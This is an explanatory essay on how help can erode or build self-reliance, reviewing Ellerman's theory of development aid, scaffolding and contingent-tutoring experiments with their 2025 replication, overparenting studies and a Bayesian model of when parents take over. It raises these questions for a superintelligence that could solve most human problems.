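# When help undermines self-reliance: what parenting and development aid suggest for a superintelligence

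## How help can weaken the person helped

Someone able to solve another person's problem can do so, teach the person how, or stand back. A parent faces this choice when a child gets stuck on a puzzle, and a donor government faces it when a poorer country cannot pay for its clinics. The choice affects both whether the problem is solved now and how well the child or country will manage the next one. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this later effect because help sometimes leaves people less able to manage alone.

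Mathematicians faced this question in 2026. In August, OpenAI began training an internal model that within a month had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Mathematicians want such problems solved, but the signatories explain that they often choose a student's problem for the skills the student will develop by working on it. They worry that AI now provides the answer without the years of training that used to produce a person who understood it. They also write that AI could deepen and speed up real mathematical study, and they do not ask AI companies to stay out of mathematics. OpenAI published a large batch of results in October and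 took advice from an independent group on how to release them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at virtually all tasks, would be in OpenAI's position on nearly every problem people have. If it solved them all, people might have little reason or opportunity to do things for themselves. Some writers argue that it should hold back for this reason, as a good parent would.

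### Ellerman's conundrum

David Ellerman, a philosopher and economist who spent ten years at the World Bank, develops a general theory of this problem in *External Assistance to Autonomy* (2025). He asks how outside help can make someone independent of it. He distinguishes the helper from the doer, whose task or life it is. He argues that the more a helper achieves directly, the more the helper's effort replaces the doer's. He finds the same puzzle in education, where the philosopher Leonard Nelson asked how a teacher can influence pupils so that outside influences no longer determine what they think.

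Ellerman calls the goal autonomy, which includes acting from one's own motives. Self-reliance is narrower and means the doer's ability to manage a task or a life without the helper. A self-reliant adult may have had a lot of help as a child.

Ellerman calls help that works against autonomy "unhelpful help". It takes two forms. In the first, which he calls social engineering, the helper overrides the doer's own direction. Ellerman pictures doers trying to find their way through a maze while the helper, who can see the way out from a helicopter, pushes them along it with instructions, rewards and penalties. His main example, in the draft of his book *Helping People Help Themselves* (2004), is World Bank lending for policy reform. These loans could carry well over a hundred conditions, and the Bank released many of them in instalments that depended, at least in theory, on a government's progress.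 A government that reforms its health system to get the next instalment has a reason to do the parts that the lender can check, and much less reason to do the rest. Domestic opponents can also present the reform as giving in to foreigners.

Ellerman's *Helping People Help Themselves* (2001), an earlier World Bank paper with the same main title, uses a numerical example to show where overriding begins. A helper offers a free resource that the doer needs for a project but could instead sell for 75. If the project is worth 100 to the doer, the doer will use the resource for it whether or not the helper requires this. If the project is worth only 50, the doer will sell the resource unless the helper makes the project a condition of the aid. Under that condition, the doer chooses the project, since the alternative is to gain nothing. The helper's condition has then supplied the motive, and Ellerman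 calls the aid distorting.

One could object to Ellerman's example that a project worth 50 to a government might be worth 100 to society as a whole. He grants that the helper would then have a reason to pay for it, but argues that governments carry out bought reforms half-heartedly and drop them when the money stops. Testing that claim would require evidence about how governments behave, which the example's arithmetic doesn't provide.

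The second form of unhelpful help is benevolence that weakens people's reason to act for themselves. The helper imposes nothing, but over time the help becomes a reward for staying in need. Ellerman's standard example is charitable relief that goes on for years. He compares it to insurance, where people with complete cover against accidents may take fewer precautions, a problem economists call moral hazard. He quotes a 1952 memo by Robert Marjolin, a French official he describes as the architect of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to western Europe after the Second World War. Marjolin thought that the constant possibility of calling on American money was "a factor destructive of willpower", and that governments would put off the difficult policies they needed to become self-supporting. This is one official's opinion, and the memo is quoted without any measurement of the effect.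 Ellerman calls the Marshall Plan perhaps the most successful development assistance in modern history, though he also thinks it fortunate that the Korean War led the United States to wind the aid down.

The two forms can occur together. In *Helping self-help*, Ellerman (2007) describes how George Pullman, an American industrialist, built a town for his workers with libraries, schools, parks and a gymnasium. The workers had to live there and pay him rent. When Pullman cut wages but not rents during a depression, they went on strike, and he could not understand what he saw as their ingratitude. Ellerman agrees with the reformer Jane Addams, who thought that Pullman had provided for every need except autonomy. She may have been right, but a wage cut with no cut in rent would anger any landlord's tenants, so the story is weaker evidence for the theory than Ellerman suggests.

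### Indirect help

Ellerman prefers help that leaves the doer with a stake over no help at all. For example, the helper might require the doer to match the helper's money or pay for the first stage of a project. Refusing all help would remove moral hazard, but as with abolishing insurance, people would also lose the protection.

Ellerman's more general answer is that help should be indirect. The helper should supply the means and let the person being helped decide how to use them. He borrows an illustration about a father who has ten minutes to teach his child the meanings of English words. The father could explain a handful of words, or he could show the child how to use a dictionary. The child would then know no new words but could look up any number of them without him. Money can also be indirect help. If a parent gives a daughter 100 dollars to spend as she likes and she spends 50 of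 it on a bus ticket to visit relatives, the gift enabled a trip she already wanted to make. If the parent had given her the money on condition that she visit the relatives, the gift would have supplied part of her motive.

Supporting people's own initiative is harder to do repeatedly than once. Ellerman points out that a foundation can do this at first by paying for a project people had already started. But word soon spreads that money is available, and people begin to design projects to attract it. Even unconditional help changes what people do if they expect it to continue.

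Ellerman built the theory largely by drawing on writers from different fields, among them the educator John Dewey, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers and the economist Albert Hirschman, and he says that their agreement increases his confidence. But he chose these writers for their common themes, so their agreement is limited evidence, and it doesn't show how large the harm from direct help usually is. He also concedes an important exception. A helper can simply vaccinate children, because they don't need to learn anything for the vaccine to work. Ellerman regards such cases as very special and complains that aid agencies treat them as typical. If he is wrong and most of the problems a helper faces are like vaccination, the helper could do a lot of good by just solving them.

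### How help erodes or builds self-reliance

Overriding and undercutting describe what the helper does. To look for the effects, researchers also need to specify what changes in the doer. Help may erode self-reliance in at least four ways.

Help can weaken people when they take it as a sign that they could not have managed alone. Young children already draw this conclusion about others. In *When Helping Hurts*, Sierksma and Shutts (2020) showed 4- to 6-year-olds groups that received help and groups that did not. The children thought the helped groups were less smart, though not less nice.

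When recipients expect a helper to rescue them, they have less to gain from their own effort. Marjolin feared this, and economists study the helper's side of it as the Samaritan's dilemma. It can happen without any loss of confidence, since a government that is sure of its abilities may still prefer to let someone else pay.

Loss of practice means that a person never learns a skill, or loses it, because the helper does the work. The first version of Ellerman's *Helping People Help Themselves* (2000) gives the example of a person who is always driven places by someone else and becomes less able to get there alone.

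The fourth, displaced accountability, applies mainly to governments and other organisations. One that depends on its helper for money may start answering to the helper instead of its own people. Ellerman cites the political scientist Deborah Bräutigam, who argued that large amounts of aid over long periods can create incentives that damage state institutions.

Help can also build self-reliance. A helper can teach the doer a skill or method to use later without the helper. There can also be a threshold effect, where doers below some level of means stay stuck until a large enough push lets them go on alone. For instance, a farmer who cannot afford an ox may never earn enough to buy one, but may support a family for years after being given one. The United Nations Millennium Project made a similar argument about whole countries in 2005, when it called for a "big push" of investment to get poor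 economies out of a poverty trap. Hirschman had objected to earlier plans of this kind, arguing that a country able to plan and absorb the push would hardly be underdeveloped in the first place. His objection applies less to the farmer, who only needs to look after the ox.

### Three comparisons

People often disagree about help because they are making different comparisons. They may be comparing help with no help, one kind of help with another, or continued help with its withdrawal. Evidence on one comparison may be of very little use in judging the others.

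Experiments with Dutch children show why the first two need separating. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three preregistered, randomized trials with a total of 619 children aged 7 to 9. The researchers assigned children to groups by chance, so that the groups should be alike on average, and recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In the first trial, each child solved six puzzles on a laptop and heard that three of the answers were right and three wrong, whatever the true score. The child then waited while a researcher supposedly considered whether he or she needed help. Depending on the group, the child heard that the researcher had decided to give the correct answer, a hint, or no help, and then went on to a seventh puzzle.

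The two psychologists combined the results of the three trials in a meta-analysis. Children who got an answer or a hint rated their own ability lower, enjoyed the puzzles less and thought they needed more help than children who got no help. In the third trial they also sought fewer challenges. The effects were modest. Surprisingly, hints and answers had largely similar effects, although children disliked getting answers more than getting hints. This counts against the view that indirect help avoids the harm of direct help, at least when the harm comes from signalling to children that they are incapable.

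An older American experiment found that girls, but not boys, felt less smart after receiving an answer than after receiving a hint. Every child in the experiment received help, so it couldn't show whether hints raised girls' confidence or just lowered it less than answers did.

The Dutch result also has limits. The children had not asked for help. Those in the no-help group learned that a researcher had looked at their work and decided they did not need any. That is close to praise, so praise, rather than harm from help, may explain part of the gap. The trials also measured feelings and choices within a single session, not whether a child who got a hint could solve more puzzles a month later.

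Without experiments, researchers can often show only a correlation. American studies have found, for example, that children who receive more intrusive help tend to be less motivated. The help may have discouraged them, but parents may also step in more often when a child has already lost interest.

The third comparison, between continuing help and withdrawing it, is separate because the dependence that makes the original help look like a mistake can also make it more dangerous to end that help suddenly. Suppose a country would have built better clinics if donors had never paid for any. It still might not build them if the donors left next month. It may have trained no managers and set aside no budget while donors were paying, and its patients need treatment now.

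Help can be right even if it weakens the person helped, because its immediate benefit may outweigh the later loss of ability. A family that receives food in a famine might put less work into the next harvest, but without the food it might not have survived to plant one. Ellerman accepts short-term relief in such emergencies but objects to its effects when it continues. An AI's mathematical proof can be useful to physicists and engineers even if a student loses a good problem to learn from. How much a lost skill matters also depends on whether the person will need it again, as someone who has forgotten how to drive would if their driver quit.

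## Tutoring children on a construction puzzle

One way to help people without making them dependent is to give only as much help as they need and to withdraw it as they improve. The best-known research on this idea began with *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which describes how a tutor taught 30 children aged 3 to 5 to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. The children had to make layers of different sizes by fitting pegs into holes, then stack the layers from largest to smallest. This was too hard for them at first. The tutor let each child work out as much as possible, tried spoken help before touching the blocks, and chose the next step based on how the child had just done.

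The three psychologists called this kind of help scaffolding, after the structure that builders put up and later take down. They defined it as help that lets a child or novice do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor handles the parts of the task that the child can't yet manage, and the child concentrates on the rest. Stone (1998) points out in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* that the comparison with building is imperfect. A builder needs the same scaffold again for the next similar house, but a child should need less help each time with the same puzzle, because the tutor is trying to improve the child's understanding as well as get a pyramid built.

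Wood, Bruner and Ross listed six things a tutor does: get the child interested, simplify the task, keep the child working towards the goal, point out important features, limit frustration and demonstrate solutions. David Wood gave an example of simplifying in a 2002 talk, *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*. Mothers helping with the pyramid often rested a hand over a block, which hid it and kept it from distracting the child. Several of the six, such as keeping a bored three-year-old at the table, help the child without revealing anything about the solution.

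Educators now often treat scaffolding as the practical side of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", though the 1976 paper did not mention him. Vygotsky thought a child's level could be judged both by the problems the child solves alone and by those the child solves with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. The zone is the difference between these two levels. Two children who can each build one layer of the pyramid alone may have different zones if only one can finish the pyramid with a few hints.

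Bruner already knew Vygotsky's work, having written the introduction to its first English translation in 1962. According to Stone, the education researcher Courtney Cazden was the first to connect the two ideas explicitly, in 1979. By 1985 Bruner was using Vygotsky's terms. In a passage that OER Africa (2024) reprints for teachers, he wrote that the tutor supports the task until the child has enough conscious control of a new skill to use it as a tool. Vygotsky's idea helps a teacher choose which tasks to help with, but gives little guidance on what to do next. Wood and two other colleagues had meanwhile proposed a rule for how to help.

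### The contingency rule

The rule, which Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested in 1978, is that the tutor takes more control over the next step if the child fails and less if the child succeeds. This help is "contingent" because it depends on what the child has just done. To apply the rule, the tutor needs an ordered set of levels of help. Wood's talk describes five, shown here with examples from the pyramid.

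| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourages or comments in general terms | Says "You have a go" |
| 2 | Suggests a specific step or something to look for | Suggests finding the next biggest blocks |
| 3 | Adds a gesture to the suggestion | Points to those blocks |
| 4 | Sets up the next action and leaves a simple choice | Holds out two blocks and asks which one fits |
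| 5 | Demonstrates the action | Joins two blocks while the child watches |

Suppose a girl has built the bottom layer, and the tutor tells her it's her turn (level 1). She tries to put a block on top that is too small, so the tutor suggests that she look for the next biggest blocks (level 2). She comes back with another small one, so the tutor points to the right blocks (level 3). She fetches them and fits them together. The next time she gets stuck, the tutor starts at level 2 or level 1, because she has just succeeded with level 3. Once she can build a layer with only general encouragement, the tutor can stop helping.

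Wood thought that people rarely manage to tutor like this. When a child doesn't understand, tutors tend to repeat themselves in more detail, which makes the message harder to follow. They also have to stop themselves from doing the step they have just suggested. Wood thought this strain was one reason teachers of young children are exhausted by the end of the day.

Children also do sensible things that nobody suggested. After working with more than 600 children on the pyramid, Wood was still seeing new methods, such as building from the corners outwards. If a child ignores a suggestion but does something else useful, a tutor applying the rule mechanically might treat this as failure and take more control. Ellerman would call that overriding the doer's own direction. Wood advised tutors to follow the child unless the skipped step had to come first, an approach he called "leading by following".

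### The 1978 experiment

Wood, Wood and Middleton taught 32 three-year-olds to build the pyramid, in four groups of eight. The tutor gave one group contingent help, showed the second what to do at every step, and gave the third only spoken instructions. With the fourth, the "swing" group, the tutor alternated between the least and the most explicit help, regardless of how the child was doing. Each child then tried the puzzle alone. The children who had received contingent help did significantly better than those in the other three groups.

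The reported differences were very large. Carl Hendrick, who writes about education research, puts the effect sizes between 3.25 and 5.69 in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. These figures are Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 3.25 means the average child in the better group scored higher than about 99.9% of the other group. Teaching methods that work well often have a d of around 0.5.

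With only eight children in a group, a few unusually able or keen ones could produce a large gap. Stone also noted in 1998 that the researchers had not tested the children before teaching them, so the contingent group might already have been better at the puzzle. Even so, textbooks and teacher-training courses adopted the rule, and nobody reported a direct replication for more than 45 years.

### The replication

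Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, about nine times as many as the original. They rebuilt the wooden task, the instructions and the scoring procedure, and randomly assigned the children to the same four kinds of teaching. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. According to Hendrick, several trained tutors taught the children at 26 locations, and the scorers did not know which group each child was in.

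The lessons lasted about as long as in 1978, and the tutors gave the help they were supposed to give 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in the original. Less faithful teaching is therefore unlikely to explain any difference in results.

When the children then worked alone, the researchers scored outcome, efficiency and autonomy, which are roughly how well, how directly and how independently each child built the pyramid. Contingent help gave no advantage on any of the three. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the assumption of no difference and the assumption of some difference. They strongly favoured no difference.

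The children who received demonstrations, spoken instructions or swing teaching did about as well in the replication as in the original 1978 experiment. Only the original contingent group stood out, and its eight children attempted the task far more often than children in the replication did. Hendrick suggests that they may have been more motivated or confident. Good tutoring could also have made them more active, but then the much larger contingent group in the replication should have become more active too.

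After publishing the results, Smit wrote to Wood, who replied that the "ecology" of young children had changed a lot, though he still thought that preschoolers could learn the task. Hendrick objects that this explains little without saying what has changed. The other three groups' scores also count against Wood's explanation, because they should have changed too if children had become generally better or worse at such puzzles since the 1970s. Wood could still be right if today's children differ only in how they respond to contingent help, but neither experiment gives a reason to think so.

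Smit's own hypothesis is that inattention might explain why contingent help failed at this age. Many of the children lost interest, and a tutor can't easily adjust help to a child's last move if the child is no longer attending to the puzzle. The children's language ability also varied widely, and older three-year-olds did much better than younger ones. But inattention doesn't explain why contingent help appeared to work so well on three-year-olds in 1978. Chance seems the most likely reason for that result.

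The order of the levels may also be wrong. The rule treats a demonstration as more help than any spoken suggestion, but a tutor who talks a child through every tiny step may leave the child less to do than one who silently points at a block. It is also not always clear what counts as failure. Some children in the replication were shy and slow to start, and a tutor had to guess whether they were stuck or thinking. Others wanted to finish quickly and asked for more help as soon as they had received some, though the tutor wanted them to work independently.

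All four groups received help, so both experiments compare one kind of help with another. In the replication, demonstrating each step left children about as able to build the pyramid alone as carefully adjusted help did. This counts against the view that a helper should always prefer a hint to an answer. However, one lesson gives a child little time to start relying on demonstrations, so we can infer little from this result about the effects of years of demonstrations.

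### When to step in

Wood had doubts about part of his theory long before the replication. The contingency rule covers how much help to give once the tutor has decided to step in, but not when to step in. In his 2002 talk he said of that decision, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore". He did not believe anyone could say in advance how long a particular learner should struggle.

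He and Heather Wood had run into the problem when they designed computer tutors, because a programmer has to specify when the program steps in. The commercial programs they looked at stepped in after a fixed time or number of attempts. The Woods' programs instead helped only when a child asked, and the contingency rule determined how much help they gave.

One program taught algebra, mainly to 11- to 13-year-olds. The psychologist John Anderson had warned that children might avoid effort by asking for help until the program gave them the answer. Wood found no sign that this was a general problem. After he allowed for what children already knew, those who asked for help instead of risking another error tended to learn more, and the link was strongest among weaker students. But weaker students were less likely to ask after a mistake, and some made as many as 30 unsuccessful attempts in a row.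 These are correlations, and children who asked for help may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about understanding the problem.

A second program taught arithmetic and chose problems to suit what each child could already do. Weaker children using it asked for help as readily as stronger ones. Wood had believed that weaker students were generally worse at managing their own learning, but he now suspected that many of them had been getting problems that were too hard. If he is right, a helper can wait to be asked, provided the task is within the learner's reach. Waiting may also avoid some of the discouragement that Sierksma and Brummelman found, since the children in their trials had not asked for the help they received.

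### Adjusting help in other settings

In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it never works, and that teachers received too simple a recipe for it. Her experiment tested one rule in one lesson with three-year-olds. Scaffolding more generally means supporting a learner and withdrawing the support as the learner's skill grows, which usually takes longer than one lesson.

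Two small studies that Stone describes had more encouraging results. Pacifici and Bearison (1991) tested 29 three-year-olds on puzzles before and after they received help with a similar one. Children improved more with an experimenter who adjusted each prompt to their progress than with their own mothers, who helped as they thought best. But the experimenter and the mothers may have differed in many other ways. Day and Cordon (1993) taught a balance-scale task to 64 third graders, about 8 or 9 years old. Those who received adjusted help learned faster and retained more.

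The results were less clear in ordinary classrooms. In *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (2015), van de Pol, Volman and colleagues studied 30 Dutch teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15 during a five-lesson project on the European Union. They trained 17 of the teachers to find out what students understood before helping them. In one example, a teacher asks what "internal market" means, and a student answers that it has to do with the market on Sunday. A contingent teacher might then ask whether the student can relate the term to the European Union and trade. A teacher who says "okay, please continue working" reduces control when the student needs more help.

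Training raised the share of exchanges in which teachers followed the rule from 43% to 87%. But students whose teachers followed it more closely did not learn more overall. On a multiple-choice test, contingent help seemed to work better when groups worked alone longer between the teacher's visits. The evidence for this is weak, because the pattern appeared only after the researchers adjusted for students' effort and did not appear on their other test of knowledge.

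The evidence is better that beginners need more help than experienced learners. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants in a meta-analysis, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Learners who knew little about a subject learned more with high support than with low support, with an effect size of 0.505, while those who already knew a lot learned more with low support. This supports reducing help as people improve, but the meta-analysis mostly concerns which kind of teaching suits which learners. It doesn't directly test the effect of gradually withdrawing support from the same person.

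How the helper withdraws support may matter too. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found larger gains in studies where teaching software kept its support in place than in studies where it removed support on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can take help away from a student who still needs it. But the comparison was between studies, and the programs may also have differed in other ways. Australian Catholic University's evidence summary on problem-based learning lists both removing and adding support as beneficial.

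## Adults who finish a child's puzzle

Wood's tutors wanted each child to be able to build the pyramid alone. Adults who are in a hurry, or who hate to watch a child struggle, often finish the job themselves. Taking over here means completing a task that someone else was attempting. Parents do it with zips, shoelaces and homework. Psychologists call it overparenting when a child of that age could have managed the task.

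### The box that would not open

For *Children persist less when adults take over* (2021), Julia Leonard, a psychologist at Yale, and four colleagues first observed 34 families. Parents who took over more had less persistent children. This is only a correlation, and the lack of persistence may have come first.

They then ran an experiment with 90 four- and five-year-olds. With some children, an adult took over a puzzle, saying "Hmm…this is hard, why don't I just do it for you" (quoted by Sierksma and Brummelman). With others, the adult taught the child instead. A baseline group did no puzzle. Each child then received a box that was impossible to open, and the researchers timed how long the child kept trying. Since no child could succeed, the time reflected persistence rather than skill.

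The children whose puzzle the adult had finished gave up soonest. Those the adult had taught tried for no longer than the baseline group. This comparison shows that the gap between the two groups arose because taking over made children less persistent, not because teaching made them more so.

The baseline children heard nothing that could have worked as praise, unlike the no-help group in the Dutch trials described earlier. They may have been fresher when they came to the box, because they had not just struggled with a puzzle. But the children in the teaching group had also worked on a puzzle, and they kept trying longer than the children whose puzzle the adult had finished.

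Dutch children who got a hint felt less able, whereas Leonard's teaching group persisted about as well as the baseline. The Dutch children were older, and their hint came with a researcher's judgment that they needed it. Teaching may do less harm without that judgment. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a child can feel less able but still keep trying.

Leonard and colleagues next tried to remove the harm by having the adult present taking over as taking turns, which should imply nothing about the child's ability, but this did not help. Perhaps the children didn't believe the explanation, or perhaps losing the chance to finish a puzzle is discouraging whatever the adult says.

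The study took place in one museum, the children tried the box within minutes of the puzzle, and the researchers did not measure whether the children learned anything. Giving up on an impossible box is also sensible, and it is a bad sign only if the same child would give up too soon on things that are possible. One takeover by a stranger may also have very different effects from years of takeovers by a parent, which psychologists study by following families over time.

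### Why a child might stop trying

Leonard and colleagues proposed two explanations. Children may take the adult's action as a sign that they can't do the task themselves, or they may come to expect an adult to step in whenever something gets hard. Either belief gives a child less reason to keep pulling at the box, so we can't tell from how long a child tries which explanation is right.

Sierksma and Shutts found that children of this age see others who get help as less able. *Young children use offers of help to infer relative task difficulty* (Conine-Nakano, Marie-Rose and colleagues, 2025) found that an offer of help is enough to have this effect. In a second study, 45 children also rated a task as harder if a student had received help with it. A child whose puzzle an adult finishes could therefore conclude "I'm bad at this" or "this is hard", and the second is much less damaging. In Leonard's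 study, the adult had even said that the puzzle was hard. Citizens who see foreigners running their clinics may similarly blame either their government or the difficulty of the job.

Taking over for one child can also affect what other children think of themselves. In *Hidden costs of overparenting* (2025), Wang, Shachnai and Leonard told 50 children aged 6 to 8 that they had solved three puzzles out of ten, while three other children their age had solved seven, eight and nine. Children who heard that the others' parents had done many of the puzzles gave their own ability a median rating of 4 on a six-point scale, compared with 3 among those who heard that the parents had only watched.

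Children may not suspect that a parent helped. When the same researchers showed 32 children an impressive drawing and said a child their age had made it, 26 explained its quality by that child's ability, effort or choices. But when the researchers suggested a parent's help as a possible explanation, about half chose it. A girl who sees a classmate's science project may well underestimate her own ability if the classmate's father built it.

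The evidence on rescue is more mixed, because expecting help can make children more ambitious. Shannon, Conine-Nakano and colleagues (2024), in *Young children strategically adapt to unreliable social partners*, gave children aged 4 to 6 a jar of coloured crayons that the researchers had secretly glued shut. The child could ring a bell for help. For half the children, the researcher came back and opened the jar. For the others, she came back too late, said she had been busy, and offered a single brown crayon instead. She then did the same with a bag of paint pens.

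The child next chose between an easy puzzle worth one sticker and a hard one worth five, which the researcher said most children needed help with. She promised to come if the child called. Of the 30 children she had helped before, 19 chose the hard puzzle, compared with 10 of the 30 she had let down. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which children could see the puzzles, 22 and 16 chose the hard one. The evidence is weak, because the Bayes factor for the later version was 3.5, short of the 10 the researchers had hoped for, and the earlier version was inconclusive. Children who had been let down may also have doubted that they would get the five stickers.

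If the finding holds up, the kind of help a child expects matters. Shannon's children expected someone to come if they called, which made a hard puzzle less risky to try. A child who expects an adult to finish the puzzle has no need to try it. Reliable help on request may therefore encourage effort, even if adults discourage it when they take over uninvited.

### Why parents take over

Parents take over less when they think their child is learning something. In *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*, Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 77 American parents of four- and five-year-olds. The parents reported taking over less on tasks they saw as good opportunities to learn, which were mostly academic. They didn't usually see getting dressed as one, so the researchers tried to change how parents saw it.

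In experiments with 140 parents, researchers asked each child to put on hockey gear, including shin guards and a chest guard with several straps. Few preschoolers have worn hockey gear, so most of the children were beginners. The researchers told families that the children were getting ready for a game, which made parents less aware that anyone was watching how they helped.

Before the child started, each parent read a note with a "fun fact". Some parents read that dressing builds skills such as problem-solving and self-confidence. In one of the experiments, the comparison note said that dressing up would help the child engage with the museum. Both notes described a benefit to the child, but only the first mentioned learning.

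Calling the task a learning opportunity reduced how often parents took over by nearly half. Leonard and Shachnai report in *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood* that the average fell from 8.6 actions, such as fastening a strap, to 4.4. Most of this help was unnecessary. Given only spoken guidance, 20 other children of the same age completed an average of 18.8 of the 19 actions needed to put on the gear.

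The reduction is large for a change that takes only a few sentences, and it occurred whether the note described a big or a small opportunity to learn. But the parents acted on the note within minutes. The experiments do not show whether they would still hold back on a school morning a month later, or whether their children became more persistent. Leonard and Shachnai leave the long-term effects on children to future work.

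Parents may also take over because they underestimate their children. In *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices* (2025), Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard asked 100 parents how much of various tasks their four- or five-year-old could do alone. The parents' estimates were about 20 percentage points too low on average, and the gap was larger for practical tasks than for academic ones. They also thought a child would take 5.5 minutes to put on the hockey gear, when it took 2.8.

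That comparison used what children of this age can usually do, so some parents could have been right about their own child. The researchers therefore asked 30 other parents to predict how their own child would do on the tasks, then had them watch. These parents were also too pessimistic, though the children of those who expected less were slower. The parents seem to have foreseen that their child would struggle, but not that the child would succeed. Afterwards, 40% mentioned without prompting that their child was more capable than they had realised, and 37% said they intended to allow more independence.

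Almost every child could finish these tasks, so underestimates were easy to find and overestimates were nearly impossible. Parents might be too optimistic about a task that half of four-year-olds fail. Earlier researchers who asked about simple skills, such as counting, often found that parents overrated their three- to five-year-olds.

Parents who rated their child as less capable took over more, with the hockey gear and with puzzles. But they gave these ratings after the task, so a father might have rated his son lower because he had just fastened most of the straps himself. An experiment that Leonard and Shachnai summarise is better evidence that parents' beliefs affect how much they take over. Parents whose expectations the researchers had raised took over an average of 9.0 actions, compared with 12.3 and 14.1 in two other groups.

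### A model of when to take over

Wood doubted that anyone could say in advance how long a learner should struggle. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for a parent who knows what success and waiting are worth but is unsure how able the child is. It treats the parent's choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model a series of decisions by someone who cannot directly see an important fact, here the child's skill.

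The child makes one attempt after another, each with the same chance of success. The parent doesn't know this chance but has a belief about it, which the model represents as a Beta distribution. Two numbers, α and β, describe the belief. They work roughly like counts of past successes and failures, and the chance of success that the parent expects is

p = α / (α + β).

Each failure adds 1 to β, so p falls. A success ends the task, and α therefore never changes while the parent is waiting.

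Before each attempt, the parent either takes over or waits. Taking over ends the task and earns a reward of r_takeover. If the child succeeds alone, the reward is r_success, which is larger because it includes what the child learns and the satisfaction of having done it. Waiting for an attempt subtracts a penalty, r_c, for time or frustration. In the paper's prose this penalty applies only to failures, but in its equation it applies to every attempt, and the calculations below follow the equation.

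The value V of the parent's position is the better of the two options:

V(α, β) = max{ r_takeover, −r_c + p × r_success + (1 − p) × V(α, β + 1) }

The value of the second option combines the penalty for waiting, the chance that the child succeeds, and the chance that the child fails and the parent chooses again with a lower estimate of the child's skill. To solve the equation, the researchers assume the parent takes over after some large number of failures, then work backwards from that point.

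A simpler rule follows from the equation. Suppose the parent plans to allow just one more attempt and then take over. Compared with taking over now, this gains r_success − r_takeover if the child succeeds and costs r_c either way. The parent should therefore wait while

p × (r_success − r_takeover) ≥ r_c.

Looking one attempt ahead is enough because p only falls. If another attempt is not worth making now, no later attempt will be either.

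For example, suppose a parent has no idea how able the child is and treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a belief written Beta(1,1). Suppose also that the child's success is worth 10, the parent taking over is worth 6, and waiting subtracts 1. Success is worth 4 more than taking over, so an attempt is worth allowing while p × 4 is at least 1, where p is the chance that the child succeeds.

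| Failures so far | Belief | p | p × 4 | What the parent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 2 | Waits |
| 1 | Beta(1,2) | 1/3 | 1.33 | Waits |
| 2 | Beta(1,3) | 1/4 | 1 | Waits |
| 3 | Beta(1,4) | 1/5 | 0.8 | Takes over |

The parent waits through three failures and then takes over. After two failures, waiting and taking over are equally good, and the model has the parent wait when there is a tie. Working backwards through the value equation gives the parent's starting position a value of about 7.17, compared with 6 for taking over immediately.

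If the penalty for waiting is 2, because the family is late for school, the parent waits through only one failure. If the penalty is 1 but the child's success is worth 14, the parent waits through seven. If the child really has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the parent will take over in 80% of cases when willing to wait through one failure, 51% when willing to wait through three and 21% when willing to wait through seven.

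In the model, a parent who underestimates a child might start from Beta(1,3), expecting a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. With the original rewards and costs, this parent takes over after a single failure. Taking over ends the task before the child can prove the parent wrong, so the low opinion can persist. This may be why watching their children finish changed some parents' minds.

In this model, taking over is sometimes right, because a parent with less time loses more by waiting and should take over sooner. According to a symposium summary by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The cognitive science of caregiving* (2025), parents with lower incomes consistently took over more, and the researchers were investigating whether parents' beliefs about what they stood to lose explained this.

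### The model and the hockey gear

Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents from the hockey-gear experiments. They divided the dressing into 11 steps and measured each step's difficulty by how long other children had taken to do it. As the model predicts, parents took over more on harder steps, when they rated their child as less capable, and when their note had not mentioned learning. Parents who thought their child was highly skilled took over at about the same rate regardless of the note or the difficulty of the step.

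The researchers also tried versions of the model that ignored either the parent's belief or the difficulty of each step, but only the full version reproduced all of these patterns. This is reasonable evidence that parents respond to skill, difficulty and learning, but weaker evidence that they do anything like the model's calculation. A parent who followed a rough habit such as "help more when it looks hard" would often behave the same way.

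Some of the model's numbers are also implausible as descriptions of what parents think. The researchers set the expected chance of success in each second by raising the average child's chance to a higher power for each point lower on the five-point rating scale. On a step that takes the average child 20 seconds, a parent who rated their child 2 out of 5 would expect a chance of 1 in 160,000 each second. To fit the data, the researchers also had to assume that the note about learning added 20 to a reward for success that was otherwise 1. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect on parents than its size.

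### Counting the next puzzle

The model holds the child's skill fixed during the task. The reward for success can include a lump sum for learning, but what happens on this puzzle doesn't change the child's chances on the next one, so the model leaves out later dependence. If taking over makes a child give up sooner afterwards, as in Leonard's experiment, a parent who follows the rule will take over too early unless the reward for success already includes that loss. In the worked example, adding 4 to that reward for later benefits would make the parent wait through seven failures instead of three.

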